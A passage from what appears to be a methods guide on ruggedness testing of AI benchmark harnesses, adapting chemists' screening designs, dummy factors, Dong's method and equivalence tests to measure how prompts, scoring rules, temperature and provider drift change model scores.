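When seven settings fill all seven columns, the runs provide no information about how large an effect chance alone could produce. One solution is to use a bigger table and leave some columns empty. Plackett–Burman designs exist for many multiples of four, and a design with *N* runs has room for *N* − 1 settings, so the twelve-run design has eleven columns. *MOODE* (2024), a paper on software for planning experiments, describes the twelve-run design as perhaps the most widely used of its kind. The design's first row is + + − + + + − − − + −. The same shifting rule produces the next ten rows, and the last row is all minus signs.

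| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − |
| 2 | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + |
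| 7 | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| 8 | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| 9 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + |
| 11 | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| 12 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |

In the twelve-run design, an evaluator with seven settings would have four spare columns, which chemists call dummy factors. Moving a dummy from − to + changes nothing in the harness, but the evaluator still calculates its "effect" as the mean of six runs minus the mean of the other six. Apart from any interactions mixed into it, that number comes from chance alone, so the dummies show how large an effect can look when the setting does nothing. Vander Heyden and colleagues want at least three dummies for this purpose, which limits the design to eight real settings. The four extra runs also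 reduce the standard error of each effect from 0.71*s* to 0.58*s*.

Dummies can also absorb drift, a steady change in results over time. Chemists face drift because the columns they use to separate substances age. An AI evaluation could drift because a provider's service slows down as more people use it, so more calls time out. When runs follow a planned order instead of a random one, Vander Heyden and colleagues find the table columns most affected by drift by giving each run's number the sign it has in the column and adding up the results. If the runs follow the order of the table, column A gives 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 − 5 − 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 − 10 + 11 − 12 = 0, so a steady drift cancels out. Column F is the most affected of the eleven, with −28, followed by E with −18 and G with −16. If scores rose by 0.1 points from each run to the next, column F would show an apparent effect of −28 × 0.1 ÷ 6, or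 about −0.5 points. Assigning the dummies to F, E and G is therefore sensible, although they then no longer measure chance alone. Repeating the nominal configuration before and after the other runs would show whether any drift occurred.

Vander Heyden and colleagues consider designs with more than 24 runs impractical in a laboratory. For a long procedure with many settings, they suggest two smaller tests. An evaluator could likewise test the prompt and scoring settings in one design and the scaffold and its limits in another. But this would miss interactions between the two groups. For example, a token limit could easily matter more when the prompt asks for lengthy reasoning.

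Extra runs can be used to test more settings or to learn more about how a few settings interact. Sixteen runs can screen up to 15 settings for main effects. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* used its 16 combinations for only five training choices, which let the researchers separate the effects of individual choices and pairs of choices from one another. For a first look at an unfamiliar harness, testing more settings seems better, because the evaluator doesn't yet know which pairs are worth studying.

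### Testing additions to an agent

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an eight-run design on part of a real harness in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*. They wanted a coding agent, Claude Code, to write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates fluids and rock underground. They tested four additions: a search tool for the program's documentation, a cheat sheet of its vocabulary, a file checker that the agent could call, and an automatic check that stopped the agent from finishing with an invalid file. They ran eight of the 16 possible combinations, in the same pattern that ASTM International's table gives for four settings when only columns A, B, C and E are used. With so few settings, this pattern doesn't mix the main effects with interactions between pairs of settings.

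The score measured how closely a file matched a correct one, from 0 to 1, and each combination had three runs on 17 tasks. The four combinations with the search tool averaged 0.880 and the four without it averaged 0.917, so the tool made the agent slightly worse on these tasks, with an effect of −0.037. The other three additions hardly mattered, with effects all within about 0.011 of zero.

Ho and colleagues also ran a ninth combination, with everything except the search tool, which can be used to check whether the effects add up. If they do, a combination's score should be the overall average, plus half the effect of each setting at + and minus half the effect of each setting at −. For this combination, that gives about 0.923. The actual score was 0.911, which is within the ordinary variation between runs (standard deviation 0.018).

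Their aim was to build a better agent rather than to test ruggedness. On ten harder tasks, the agent without additions scored 0.720, while the combinations they tried there, all without the search tool, scored between 0.768 and 0.789. Most of the gain came from preventing a few empty or invalid files, which score zero. A setting that makes little difference on easy tasks can matter much more on hard ones, so evaluators should screen settings on tasks as difficult as those in the final benchmark.

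### Screening fifteen parts of a prompt

Xie and colleagues, looking for a better prompt, ran what appears to be the largest screening experiment of this kind on a language model's prompt. They screened 15 instructions, such as "Think through this step by step". Every prompt contained exactly three of them, which allows 455 different prompts. Each design they compared used 21 of these, or under 5 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 GSM8K problems with every prompt, at a temperature of 0, so each design required 4,200 answers.

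Before the main experiment, they ran a small pilot on 50 problems, using a bare prompt and 15 prompts that each added one instruction. They used the results only to guess how large the effects might be, and built three designs tuned to that guess. They then compared these designs with six others, including an untuned version and a random choice of prompts.

The clearest result was that all three tuned designs gave strongly negative estimates for two instructions, one to define variables and set up equations and the other to organise the information in a table or list. In two of the designs, the instructions to think step by step and to solve each part of a problem separately also came out as helpful. In the third, no instruction reached statistical significance when Xie and colleagues fitted all 15 together.

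They checked the results on new problems, where the model scored about 83 per cent with the bare prompt. For each design, they made one prompt from the three instructions that looked best and another from the three that looked worst. With eight of the nine designs, the "worst" prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The largest gain from a "best" prompt was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The random design's "best" prompt gained 1.1 points, as much as that of one of the tuned designs. The evidence that some instructions do harm is much stronger than the evidence that the tuned designs work better. Xie and colleagues see a narrow advantage for their tuned designs, but the differences are too small to establish one, especially as each design had only one screening experiment.

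An ordinary Plackett–Burman design could have screened the 15 instructions in 16 runs, but 15 of the prompts would have contained eight instructions each and the last none. Xie and colleagues wanted short prompts, and a fixed number of instructions per prompt rules out the balance that makes the ordinary design work.

Each of the 21 prompts contains three of the 15 instructions, so each instruction appears in 4.2 prompts on average. Some must therefore appear in four prompts and others in five. Xie and colleagues describe their tuned designs as perfectly balanced in this respect, which can only mean that the counts are as equal as whole numbers allow. An instruction's effect is estimated by comparing the average score of the four or five runs that include it with the average of the 16 or 17 that don't. The estimate is less precise than it would be with an even split, because the smaller group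 has so few runs.

Each instruction also leaves less room in the prompt for the others. A prompt that contains one can hold only two of the other 14, so each of those is less likely to appear when the first is present than when it is absent. For the effects of other instructions to cancel, any two would have to appear together in one twenty-fifth of the prompts, or 0.84 times in 21. With three instructions per prompt, the average pair appears together only 0.6 times. The simple average for each instruction therefore includes some of the others' effects, and the analyst has to separate them with a statistical model. Because adding one instruction always means leaving out another, the 21 runs can show only whether an instruction does better or worse than the others. Measuring its effect against an empty prompt takes a separate run, like the bare prompt in the check on new problems.

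Most harness settings have no such limit. A tool timeout always has some value, and choosing a longer one doesn't restrict the choice of temperature. The limit applies to optional extras that share a limited space, such as instructions, worked examples or tool descriptions. If the written procedure allows only a few of these at once, an evaluator can treat two or three complete, realistic sets as alternative templates and keep the ordinary balanced table for everything else.

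## How is a real effect told from chance?

If the evaluator in the invented example ran the same eight configurations again, the seven effects would come out slightly different. Chemists express the largest effect that chance can plausibly produce as a critical effect:

critical effect = *t* × standard error of an effect

An effect larger than this, in either direction, is statistically significant. At the usual 5 per cent level, a setting with no effect has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing significant. The multiplier *t* comes from a standard table and depends on the amount of data behind the standard error, measured in "degrees of freedom". At the 5 per cent level, *t* is about 2 when there is plenty of data and much larger when there is little. The standard error can come from repeated runs, from dummy factors or from the effects under study.

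### Repeated runs

An evaluator who knows *s*, the scatter between repeated runs, can calculate the standard error of an effect directly as √(4*s*²/*N*). Suppose the evaluator in the invented example also ran the nominal configuration four times and got 70, 71, 69 and 72. The standard deviation of these scores is 1.29, so the standard error is √(4 × 1.29² ÷ 8) = 0.91 points. Four repeats give three degrees of freedom, for which *t* is 3.18, so the critical effect is 3.18 × 0.91 = 2.9 points. The effects of answer extraction (+6) and the output-token limit (+4) are above this threshold, and those of the other five settings are below it.

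With only two repeats, *t* would be 12.7 and the same scatter would give a critical effect of 11.6 points, which no setting's effect would exceed. Dejaegher and Vander Heyden, in LCGC Europe, recommend at least three degrees of freedom for this reason.

Another option is to do every run of the design twice and average each pair. The scatter *s* is then estimated from the differences *d* within the pairs, using *s*² = Σ*d*² ÷ 2*N*, with *N* degrees of freedom. If *s* were again 1.29, the critical effect would fall to 1.5 points. This takes 16 runs instead of 12, but the extra runs improve the precision of the estimated effects as well as measuring it.

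Vander Heyden and colleagues accept this estimate only if the laboratory made its repeat measurements on different days. Measurements made in one sitting vary too little, which makes the critical effect too small and produces false alarms. An evaluator who sends ten repeats to a provider in one afternoon could have the same problem, since the repeats may all run on the same servers under the same load.

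### Dummy factors

Dummies, the unused columns of a larger design, provide an estimate without any repeats. Their apparent effects should be zero, so their typical size is the standard error:

standard error = √(sum of the squared dummy effects ÷ number of dummies)

Three dummies give only three degrees of freedom, so one odd value can dominate the result, as it did in Vander Heyden and colleagues' worked example, a test of eight settings in a method for analysing tablets. For one of the substances measured, the dummy effects were −0.5, −0.2 and −2.5 percentage points. The resulting standard error was 1.48 and the critical effect was 4.7, while the largest effect of any real setting was 1.1. Leaving out the third dummy cuts the critical effect to 1.6.

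Vander Heyden and colleagues suggest that an analyst could treat such a dummy as an outlier and drop it. Doing this routinely seems risky, because dropping the largest dummy effect after seeing the results always makes the remaining effects look larger relative to the noise. A large dummy effect may also come from an interaction between real settings that the design has mixed into the empty column. Here the choice made no difference, since no real setting's effect passed either limit.

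### Dong's method

An eight-run test of seven settings has no dummies, so without repeats, chance variation can be estimated only from the seven effects themselves. Dong (1993) proposed a simple way to do this in *On the Identification of Active Contrasts in Unreplicated Fractional Factorials*. The method works if most settings do little or nothing, because most of the effects are then noise and the few real ones should stand out.

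The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the median size of the effects, ignoring their signs, and multiply by 1.5. This is a first estimate of the error, *s*₀ = 1.5 × median |*E*|.
2. Set aside every effect larger than 2.5 × *s*₀. From the *m* effects that remain, calculate a better estimate, *s*₁ = √(Σ*E*² ÷ *m*).
3. Multiply *s*₁ by the value of *t* for *m* degrees of freedom. The result is the critical effect.

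The constants come from the normal distribution, or bell curve. Half of all values drawn from a bell curve centred on zero lie within 0.675 standard deviations of zero, so multiplying the median distance from zero by about 1.5 gives the standard deviation. Only about 1 per cent lie more than 2.5 standard deviations away, so an effect that large is probably not noise and should not count towards the estimate.

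In the invented example, the effects in order of size are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 and 6. The median is 1, so *s*₀ = 1.5 and the cut-off is 3.75, which excludes the 4 and the 6. The other five give *s*₁ = √(4 ÷ 5) = 0.89. For five degrees of freedom, *t* is 2.57, so the critical effect is 2.57 × 0.89 = 2.3 points. The effects of answer extraction and the output-token limit again exceed the critical effect.

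A half-normal plot shows the same thing visually. The analyst ranks the effects by size and plots each one against the size expected from chance at that rank. Effects that are only noise fall roughly on a straight line through zero. With an error of 0.89, chance alone would make the two largest of seven effects about 1.1 and 1.5. The actual values are 4 and 6, far above the line.

Vander Heyden and colleagues apply the method to a published test of an assay for phenylbutazone, an anti-inflammatory drug. The test varied seven settings over eight runs, and the critical effect was 2.0. Six of the effects were between 0.08 and 1.04 in size. The seventh, for the age of the reference solution, was 4.9. A laboratory using this assay therefore needs a limit on the age of the reference solution, but can be more relaxed about the flow rate or the detection wavelength within the ranges tested.

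If seven settings are tested at the 5 per cent level and none of them affects the score, there is still a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Dong's method includes a stricter limit that allows for this, about 3.6 points in the invented example. Vander Heyden and colleagues advise against using the stricter limit in a ruggedness test, because it misses too many real effects and a fragile method could then pass as robust. Their advice makes sense for AI too, because a false alarm leads only to a few confirming runs or an unnecessary line in the written procedure, whereas a missed effect continues to affect the benchmark's scores.

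The method fails when many settings matter. Suppose the seven effects had been 0, 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 and 6. The median is now 4 and the cut-off rises to 15, so nothing is set aside. The critical effect is 8.7 points, so an evaluator would declare all seven settings harmless. Chemists can usually expect few real effects on the measured content of a sample, because they test small changes to a finished method. Evaluators who take their levels from other teams' varied practices have less reason to expect this, so dummies or repeats are safer for them.

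### Scores made of many questions

A benchmark score is an average over questions, and statistics offers a shortcut for the error of such an average. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* questions right, the sampling variance of its score is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. For a model that scores 77 per cent on 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond:

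standard error of one run = √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198) = 0.030, or 3.0 points

With 3.0 in place of *s*, an effect in an eight-run design has a standard error of 2 × 3.0 ÷ √8 = 2.1 points. The critical effect would be about 4 points, and the test would miss most smaller effects.

This calculation overstates the uncertainty because it treats the eight runs as if each had drawn its own 198 questions. Much of the 3.0 points comes from the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set. All eight runs use the same set, so that luck affects them equally and cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one average from another.

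A better analysis works question by question. For each question, the evaluator takes the share of correct answers in the four runs with a setting at + and subtracts the share in the four runs with it at −. Statisticians call this difference a contrast. The average of the contrasts is exactly the effect calculated from whole scores, and their spread gives its standard error:

standard error = standard deviation of the contrasts ÷ √*n*

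Here is an invented set of results for the extraction rule on 198 questions:

| Type of question | Number | Correct with lenient rule | Correct with strict rule | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 111 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 27 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Often in the wrong format | 36 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +0.5 |
| Varies by chance | 24 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.25 |

The effect is (36 × 0.5 − 24 × 0.25) ÷ 198, or +6.1 points. The contrasts have a standard deviation of 0.223, so the standard error is 0.223 ÷ √198, or 1.6 points instead of 2.1. The marks on most questions never change, so those questions add nothing to the noise. An evaluator can do this for every setting from the same eight runs, because the balanced design cancels the effects of the other settings within each question, as it does in the overall scores. The evaluator only needs to have saved the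 mark for every question in every run.

Comparisons between models benefit in the same way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when models solve about half of them. If the analyst compares only overall scores, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Matching the scores problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects larger gains in controlled experiments on similar models, so the gains should be larger when comparing two configurations of one model.

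### Variation between questions and between repeats

Both Miller and Wang split the variance of a score into two parts. One part arises because questions differ in difficulty, and the other because a model may answer the same question rightly in one run and wrongly in the next. For an effect in a ruggedness test with *N* runs, the corresponding formula is

variance of an effect = (*V* + 4*σ*²/*N*) ÷ *n*

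where *V* measures how much the setting's true effect differs from question to question, and *σ*² is the average variance between repeated answers to one question. Extra runs shrink only the part containing *σ*², while extra questions shrink both.

*σ*² varies between benchmarks. Wang found that a simple model of question difficulty fits many of them, and under this model *σ*² is half of *p*(1 − *p*). For the 198 questions at 77 per cent, repeat variation alone would give an effect a standard error of 1.5 points and a critical effect of 2.9 points.

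Whether *V* should count depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Wang argues that an evaluation normally measures an underlying ability, so its error must allow for a different choice of questions. That is right for the claim that one model is better than another. But a ruggedness test checks whether two teams would get the same score on the same benchmark, with the same questions, so the error only needs to include repeat variation. The standard error from the contrasts also includes *V*, which makes it somewhat larger than necessary.

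Repeating each question cannot make up for having too few questions, because the differences between questions remain however many answers the models give. Miller calculates the smallest difference between two models that a test with 198 questions would detect 80 per cent of the time. It is 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model and 7.5 points with ten. (Miller's stated assumptions imply slightly lower figures, 12.9 and 6.8, because the variance between questions should be 1/12 in this calculation, not 1/9.)

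A common mistake is to treat every answer as independent. Eight runs of 198 questions produce 1,584 answers, and software that makes this mistake will give the average score a standard error of 1.1 points. There are still only 198 questions, so under Wang's model the true standard error is about 2.2 points when the score is used to estimate ability on questions of this kind. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, avoids the mistake by resampling whole questions with all their answers. Miller recommends similar care when several questions concern one passage of text. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. In a ruggedness test, the evaluator would first average the contrasts within each passage.

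Marks for individual questions also give a much steadier estimate of repeat variation than overall scores do. When Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions, estimates from the five overall scores were about 500 times as variable as estimates from the answers to each question.

That comparison works only if chance affects each question separately. If many calls to a provider time out, the whole run is affected, and the evaluator can't tell from the marks for individual questions that the run was unusual. Repeated runs, dummies and Dong's method can all detect such disturbances because they work with whole runs. The error is worth calculating both ways, because if repeated scores vary much more than the marks for individual questions predict, something is affecting entire runs, and the evaluator should find it before interpreting any effect.

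### How much agents' scores vary

The best measurements of how much agents' results vary between repeat runs come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that an agent must repair, with automatic tests to check each repair. They ran all 12 combinations of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

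When no settings were changed, the highest and lowest of ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4 per cent on one scaffold, but a team that ran it once could have reported a score as low as 28.8 or as high as 32.4.

Devstral-2, the strongest model in the study, averaged 63.5 per cent over ten runs on the same scaffold. The variance formula *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* gives that score a standard error of 2.2 points, but the standard deviation across the runs was only 1.1 points. About three-quarters of the variance in the formula therefore came from differences between tasks, which every run shared.

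Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the scatter for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and for some the scatter rose. In theory, a model at temperature 0 should repeat itself exactly, but tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on which requests it processes together, can change one word, and an agent's later actions build on that word. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 that were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run began to describe a plan to search for a piece of code, and the other a plan to check the source. The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

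Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores can also change what the evaluator is measuring, so Miller advises against it and recommends averaging several answers instead. On one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent at temperature 0.

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an eight-run design gives each effect a standard error of 1.06 points and has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 3.0 points. Twelve runs give the same chance of detecting an effect of 2.4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 1 point between two agents takes 36 runs of each, or 72 in total. A screening design also needs 72 runs for that precision, but those 72 runs measure the effect of every setting in the test.

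### When no effect appears

An evaluator who runs a small, noisy test will find few significant effects, and could mistake this for ruggedness. A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect large enough to matter, or that the data were too few or too scattered to show one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call taking such a result to mean there is no effect one of the most widespread misreadings in science.

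To claim that a setting is harmless, an evaluator has to test for that directly, usually with the two one-sided tests procedure. The evaluator first chooses a margin, which is the largest effect that would not matter in practice, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger effect in either direction. At the 5 per cent level, the data do so when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the effect lies entirely inside the margin.

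*Two One-Sided t-Test*, a March 2026 leaflet from Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists, gives an example from drug manufacturing. A laboratory wanted to confirm that its method could measure residues left on equipment after cleaning. It decided beforehand that the method should find, on average, between 80 and 106.4 per cent of a known amount. Six measurements averaged 98.2 per cent, with a confidence interval from 96.2 to 100.1 per cent. The method passed because the whole interval fell within the limits.

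The table applies the rule to the invented harness example, with a margin of ±2 points. It compares the error from four repeats of the nominal configuration with the smaller error from doing every run twice, assuming the effects and scatter are the same in both cases.

| Setting | Effect | Interval with four repeats | Interval with every run doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | −2.1 to +2.1 | −1.2 to +1.2 |
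| Prompt template; retry | +1 | −1.1 to +3.1 | −0.2 to +2.2 |
| Tool timeout; context limit | −1 | −3.1 to +1.1 | −2.2 to +0.2 |
| Output-token limit | +4 | +1.9 to +6.1 | +2.8 to +5.2 |
| Answer extraction | +6 | +3.9 to +8.1 | +4.8 to +7.2 |

With four repeats, no setting passes. Even temperature, whose measured effect was zero, could have a true effect slightly above 2 points. With twice as many runs, temperature passes, but the other four small effects remain unresolved. The extra runs also show that the output-token limit changes the score by more than the margin, which four repeats had not quite established.

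Devstral-2 averaged 63.5 per cent over ten runs at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8 per cent over ten runs at 0. The published averages and standard deviations give a 90 per cent interval of about −0.8 to +1.4 points for the difference. On that scaffold, the choice between these two temperatures is harmless for anyone who can tolerate a 2-point shift, but the data don't rule out a shift of more than 1 point.

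Showing that a setting is harmless usually takes more runs than finding a large effect. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points and effects smaller than 2 points count as harmless, an eight-run design would be enough only about 20 per cent of the time to show that a setting with no effect is harmless. Twelve runs would be enough about half the time, and 20 runs about 80 per cent of the time.

The evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any setting will pass if the margin can be widened afterwards. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, bases the margin on the smallest effect of interest. For a leaderboard, this might be half the usual gap between neighbouring models. For a safety test, it might depend on how close the score is to a threshold that triggers precautions. The margin can differ by direction, as the cleaning example shows.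 A setting that makes a dangerous ability look weaker than it is could need a tighter margin than one that exaggerates it.

Small shifts from single settings can add up. Five settings that each shift the score by 1.5 points would all pass with a margin of 2, given enough runs, but a team that differed on all five could get a score 7.5 points away. A developer who wants the whole procedure to stay within 2 points therefore needs a smaller margin for each setting, or a separate check that changes several settings at once, each in the direction that lowers the score.

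### Changes during the test

All these calculations require the model to stay the same from the first run to the last, but a model hosted by a provider may not. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can change a model's weights, its safety rules or the software that runs it while customers keep using the same address and model name.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 hosted models at ten providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens, which costs little and can reveal small changes. The checks found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 models. All but three of the changes involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because their weights are published. The rate is roughly 1 per cent per model per week, so a test that finishes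 in a day will probably avoid a change, but one that takes months is at real risk.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example did the eight runs in the order of the table, and an update after run 4 lowered every later score by 3 points. Three of the four runs with a high output-token limit came before the update, but only one of the four with a low limit did. The limit would then appear to have an effect of 5.5 points instead of 4, and temperature an effect of 1.5 points instead of none, though nothing in the eight scores would look suspicious.

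Doing the runs in random order reduces the risk of mistaking a change over time for the effect of a setting, but does not remove it. Dejaegher and Vander Heyden show in LCGC Europe that a steady drift still distorts several effects after random ordering, and which ones depends on the order. The risk is greatest when an evaluator sorts the runs for convenience, for example by finishing all the runs on one provider before starting another. Any change over time then looks like a difference between providers.

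Chemists use repeated nominal runs, placed at the beginning, at intervals and at the end, to correct the other results as well as to reveal a change. If nominal runs come before and after a group of *p* runs, the correction for run *i* is

corrected score = measured score + first nominal score − [(*p* + 1 − *i*) × nominal before + *i* × nominal after] ÷ (*p* + 1)

If the nominal score falls from 70 to 67 over eight runs, the drift correction adds 2 points to the sixth run's score. This works for gradual drift but not for a sudden update, when runs before the change need no correction and runs after it need the full 3 points. A single nominal run is also weak evidence of a change, because with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two such runs can easily differ by 3 points when nothing has changed. Comparing the nominal runs question by question helps, as does checking token probabilities hourly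 where the provider supplies them.

Evaluators can also mix the runs together instead of finishing one before starting the next, which chemists usually cannot do. An eight-run test of 198 questions has 1,584 combinations of question and configuration, and these can go into one queue in random order. An update halfway through, or a slow hour at the provider, then affects all eight configurations about equally and adds a little noise to every effect instead of biasing a few. This does not work for settings that apply to a whole run, such as the number of tasks a machine handles at once.

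## How much do prompts and answer extraction change scores on question sets?

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups found that small changes in presentation could change the scores of the language models of that time. Parupudi summarises their results. Sclar and colleagues changed the formatting of prompts while keeping the meaning, and accuracy changed enough to reorder the models. No format was best for all of them. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions many times and found that one prompt gives only one point from a distribution of scores. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that the order of the answer options mattered, and linked this to questions where a model's top choices were close. Alzahrani and colleagues changed the set-up behind a public leaderboard, which moved models by several places. Researchers still disagree about how far these results apply to current models,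 and about whether the models or the scoring methods caused the changes in score.

### Twelve models under 26 configurations

Parupudi's own experiment, from August 2026, is the grid of 26 configurations described earlier, which Parupudi calls a "fragility grid". The model generates its answer in 24 of them, and the other two use likelihood scoring. The experiment tests 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The 3,679 four-option questions come from the benchmarks ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), MMLU, and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions).

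The reference configuration labels the options with letters, keeps their original order and reads the answer from generated text. Gemma 4 31B scored highest under this configuration, at 88 per cent, but its scores across the grid ranged from 31 to 89 per cent. Mixtral 8x7B had the narrowest range, from 48 to 66 per cent.

To compare the settings, Parupudi varied one at a time and counted the questions that a model still got right under every variant.

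| What varies | Number of variants | Questions right under every variant (average of 12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference configuration) | 1 | 75% |
| Option order | 6 | 60% |
| Prompt format | 4 | 40% |
| Scoring method | 3 | 31% |
| All three settings | 26 | 11% |

The scoring method had the largest effect despite having the fewest variants, but the two likelihood configurations also change the prompt. With generated answers, the prompt includes all four options and the model replies with a letter or digit. In the likelihood configurations, the prompt contains only the question, and the software calculates how probable the text of each option would be as a continuation. Hiding the options arguably makes this a different test, because a question such as "Which of these is a mammal?" makes little sense without them.

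The 31 per cent score very probably came from one of these two configurations, because Gemma 4 31B got 41 per cent of the questions right under all four generated formats in the original order. Parupudi acknowledges that two configurations of one type are weak evidence about likelihood scoring in general.

Four models came first in at least one configuration, but only two did so by clear margins. Gemma 4 31B came first in 16 configurations, by a median of 181.5 questions (about 5 percentage points), and Qwen3 14B came first in eight, by a median of 98.5 questions (about 3 points). Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B each came first in one likelihood configuration, by the narrow margins mentioned earlier. Mixtral ranked eleventh of the 12 models under the reference configuration, and it no longer comes first in any configuration if TruthfulQA is left out.

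Whether Gemma or Qwen, the two main winners, came first depended largely on the option labels. In one pair of similar templates, Gemma won under all six option orders when the labels were letters, and Qwen won under all six when they were digits. Qwen's winning scores were only 60 to 63 per cent, so Gemma must have scored at least 27 points lower with digits than with letters in every order.

Gemma's apparent weakness here may come from the harness. The lettered prompt ended by asking for the letter only, while the digit prompt ended with "Answer (1-4):". Models could write at most eight tokens, and an answer with no readable label counted as wrong, so a model that began with a sentence could reach the limit before giving the number. The rule for extracting letters could also misread answers, because it converted the output to capitals and looked for a separate A, B, C or D. The English word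 "a" would therefore count as choice A.

Parupudi's analysis does not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, but the published data include a count, for each question, of the generated answers that the rules could not read. Another researcher could use these counts to estimate how much of the format effect comes from reading failures. The grid also has no leading proprietary models, and the eight-token limit was too short for a model to reason before answering.

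### What "stable under all 26" can show

A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. Parupudi compared the 11 pairs of models that were next to each other in the ranking, using only the questions that were stable for both models in a pair. Five pairs had identical results on every such question, four differed on a single question, and in the other two the differences cancelled out. On average, unstable questions accounted for 95.7 per cent of the score gap between neighbours. Parupudi concludes that the stable questions provide no support for the order in which a leaderboard lists neighbouring models.

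This result is less surprising than it sounds because the standard is so strict. Adding a configuration can remove questions from the stable set but never add any. If a model had a 95 per cent chance of getting a question right under each configuration, independently of the others, it would have only a 26 per cent chance of getting it right under all 26. A single very poor configuration can also keep the result low, since a model that scores 31 per cent under one configuration can't be right under all of them on more than 31 per cent of the questions.

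The standard also tends to discard the questions on which a better model should outscore a worse one. Two models can differ on a stable question only if one is right all 26 times and the other is wrong all 26 times. A model with a strong misconception can be wrong every time, but a model without the relevant knowledge will usually pick the right option at least once by luck, which makes the question unstable. A model guessing at random among four options would be wrong all 26 times on about one question in 1,800. A model that always chose the first option would be right at least once on every question, because Parupudi's six orders put each option first at least once.

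For example, the neighbouring models Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.2 3B count as tied on their 230 stable questions, although their ordering is about as reliable as the grid could produce. Mixtral beat Llama by 8.2 points under the reference configuration, and Llama did not outscore it under any of the 26 configurations.

Counting how often two models change places is more informative. Gemma 4 12B was 0.1 points ahead of Qwen3 14B under the reference configuration and behind it under 21 others, so their order shouldn't be taken as evidence that either model is better. The typical configuration reversed the order of about 29 per cent of the 66 pairs. This measure also depends on the choice of configurations, but it doesn't automatically get worse as more are added.

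A score can also stay nearly the same when many of the answers behind it change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight models that reason at length before answering on 1,037 questions from past US law school admission tests. Each model answered the questions once with the options in their original order and once with the options shuffled. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, got 308 questions (30 per cent) right in one run and wrong in the other, but the gains and losses nearly balanced, so its score only moved from 56.7 to 57.5 per cent. Much of the switching was probably chance, because when this model answered the same questions five times with nothing changed, it gave five identical answers only 35 per cent of the time.

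### A scoring method that looked in the wrong place

A smaller test in Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on running and evaluating open models, helps explain why the scoring method can have large effects. One model, recorded as Qwen3 14B, answered 1,000 MMLU questions under four configurations, some of which used a chat template. A chat template wraps the prompt in markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

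| How the software finds the answer | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the generated text | Chat template, no worked examples | 77.2% |
| Reads the generated text | Chat template, five worked examples | 75.2% |
| Compares the likelihood of each choice | Plain text, five worked examples | 75.8% |
| Compares the likelihood of each letter at the start of the reply | Chat template | 21.1% |

The first three scores are within 2 points of each other. The last is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The software read the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position in the reply, but with this template the letter did not reliably come first, so the software was often measuring something other than the model's answer.

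This is a plain error, and reporting it as a 56-point sensitivity of MMLU to the scoring method would be misleading. Among the configurations that worked, scoring by likelihood or by generated text made little difference. But if the written procedure specifies only "score by likelihood", a competent evaluator could make this mistake while following it, and a ruggedness test is meant to find such mistakes.

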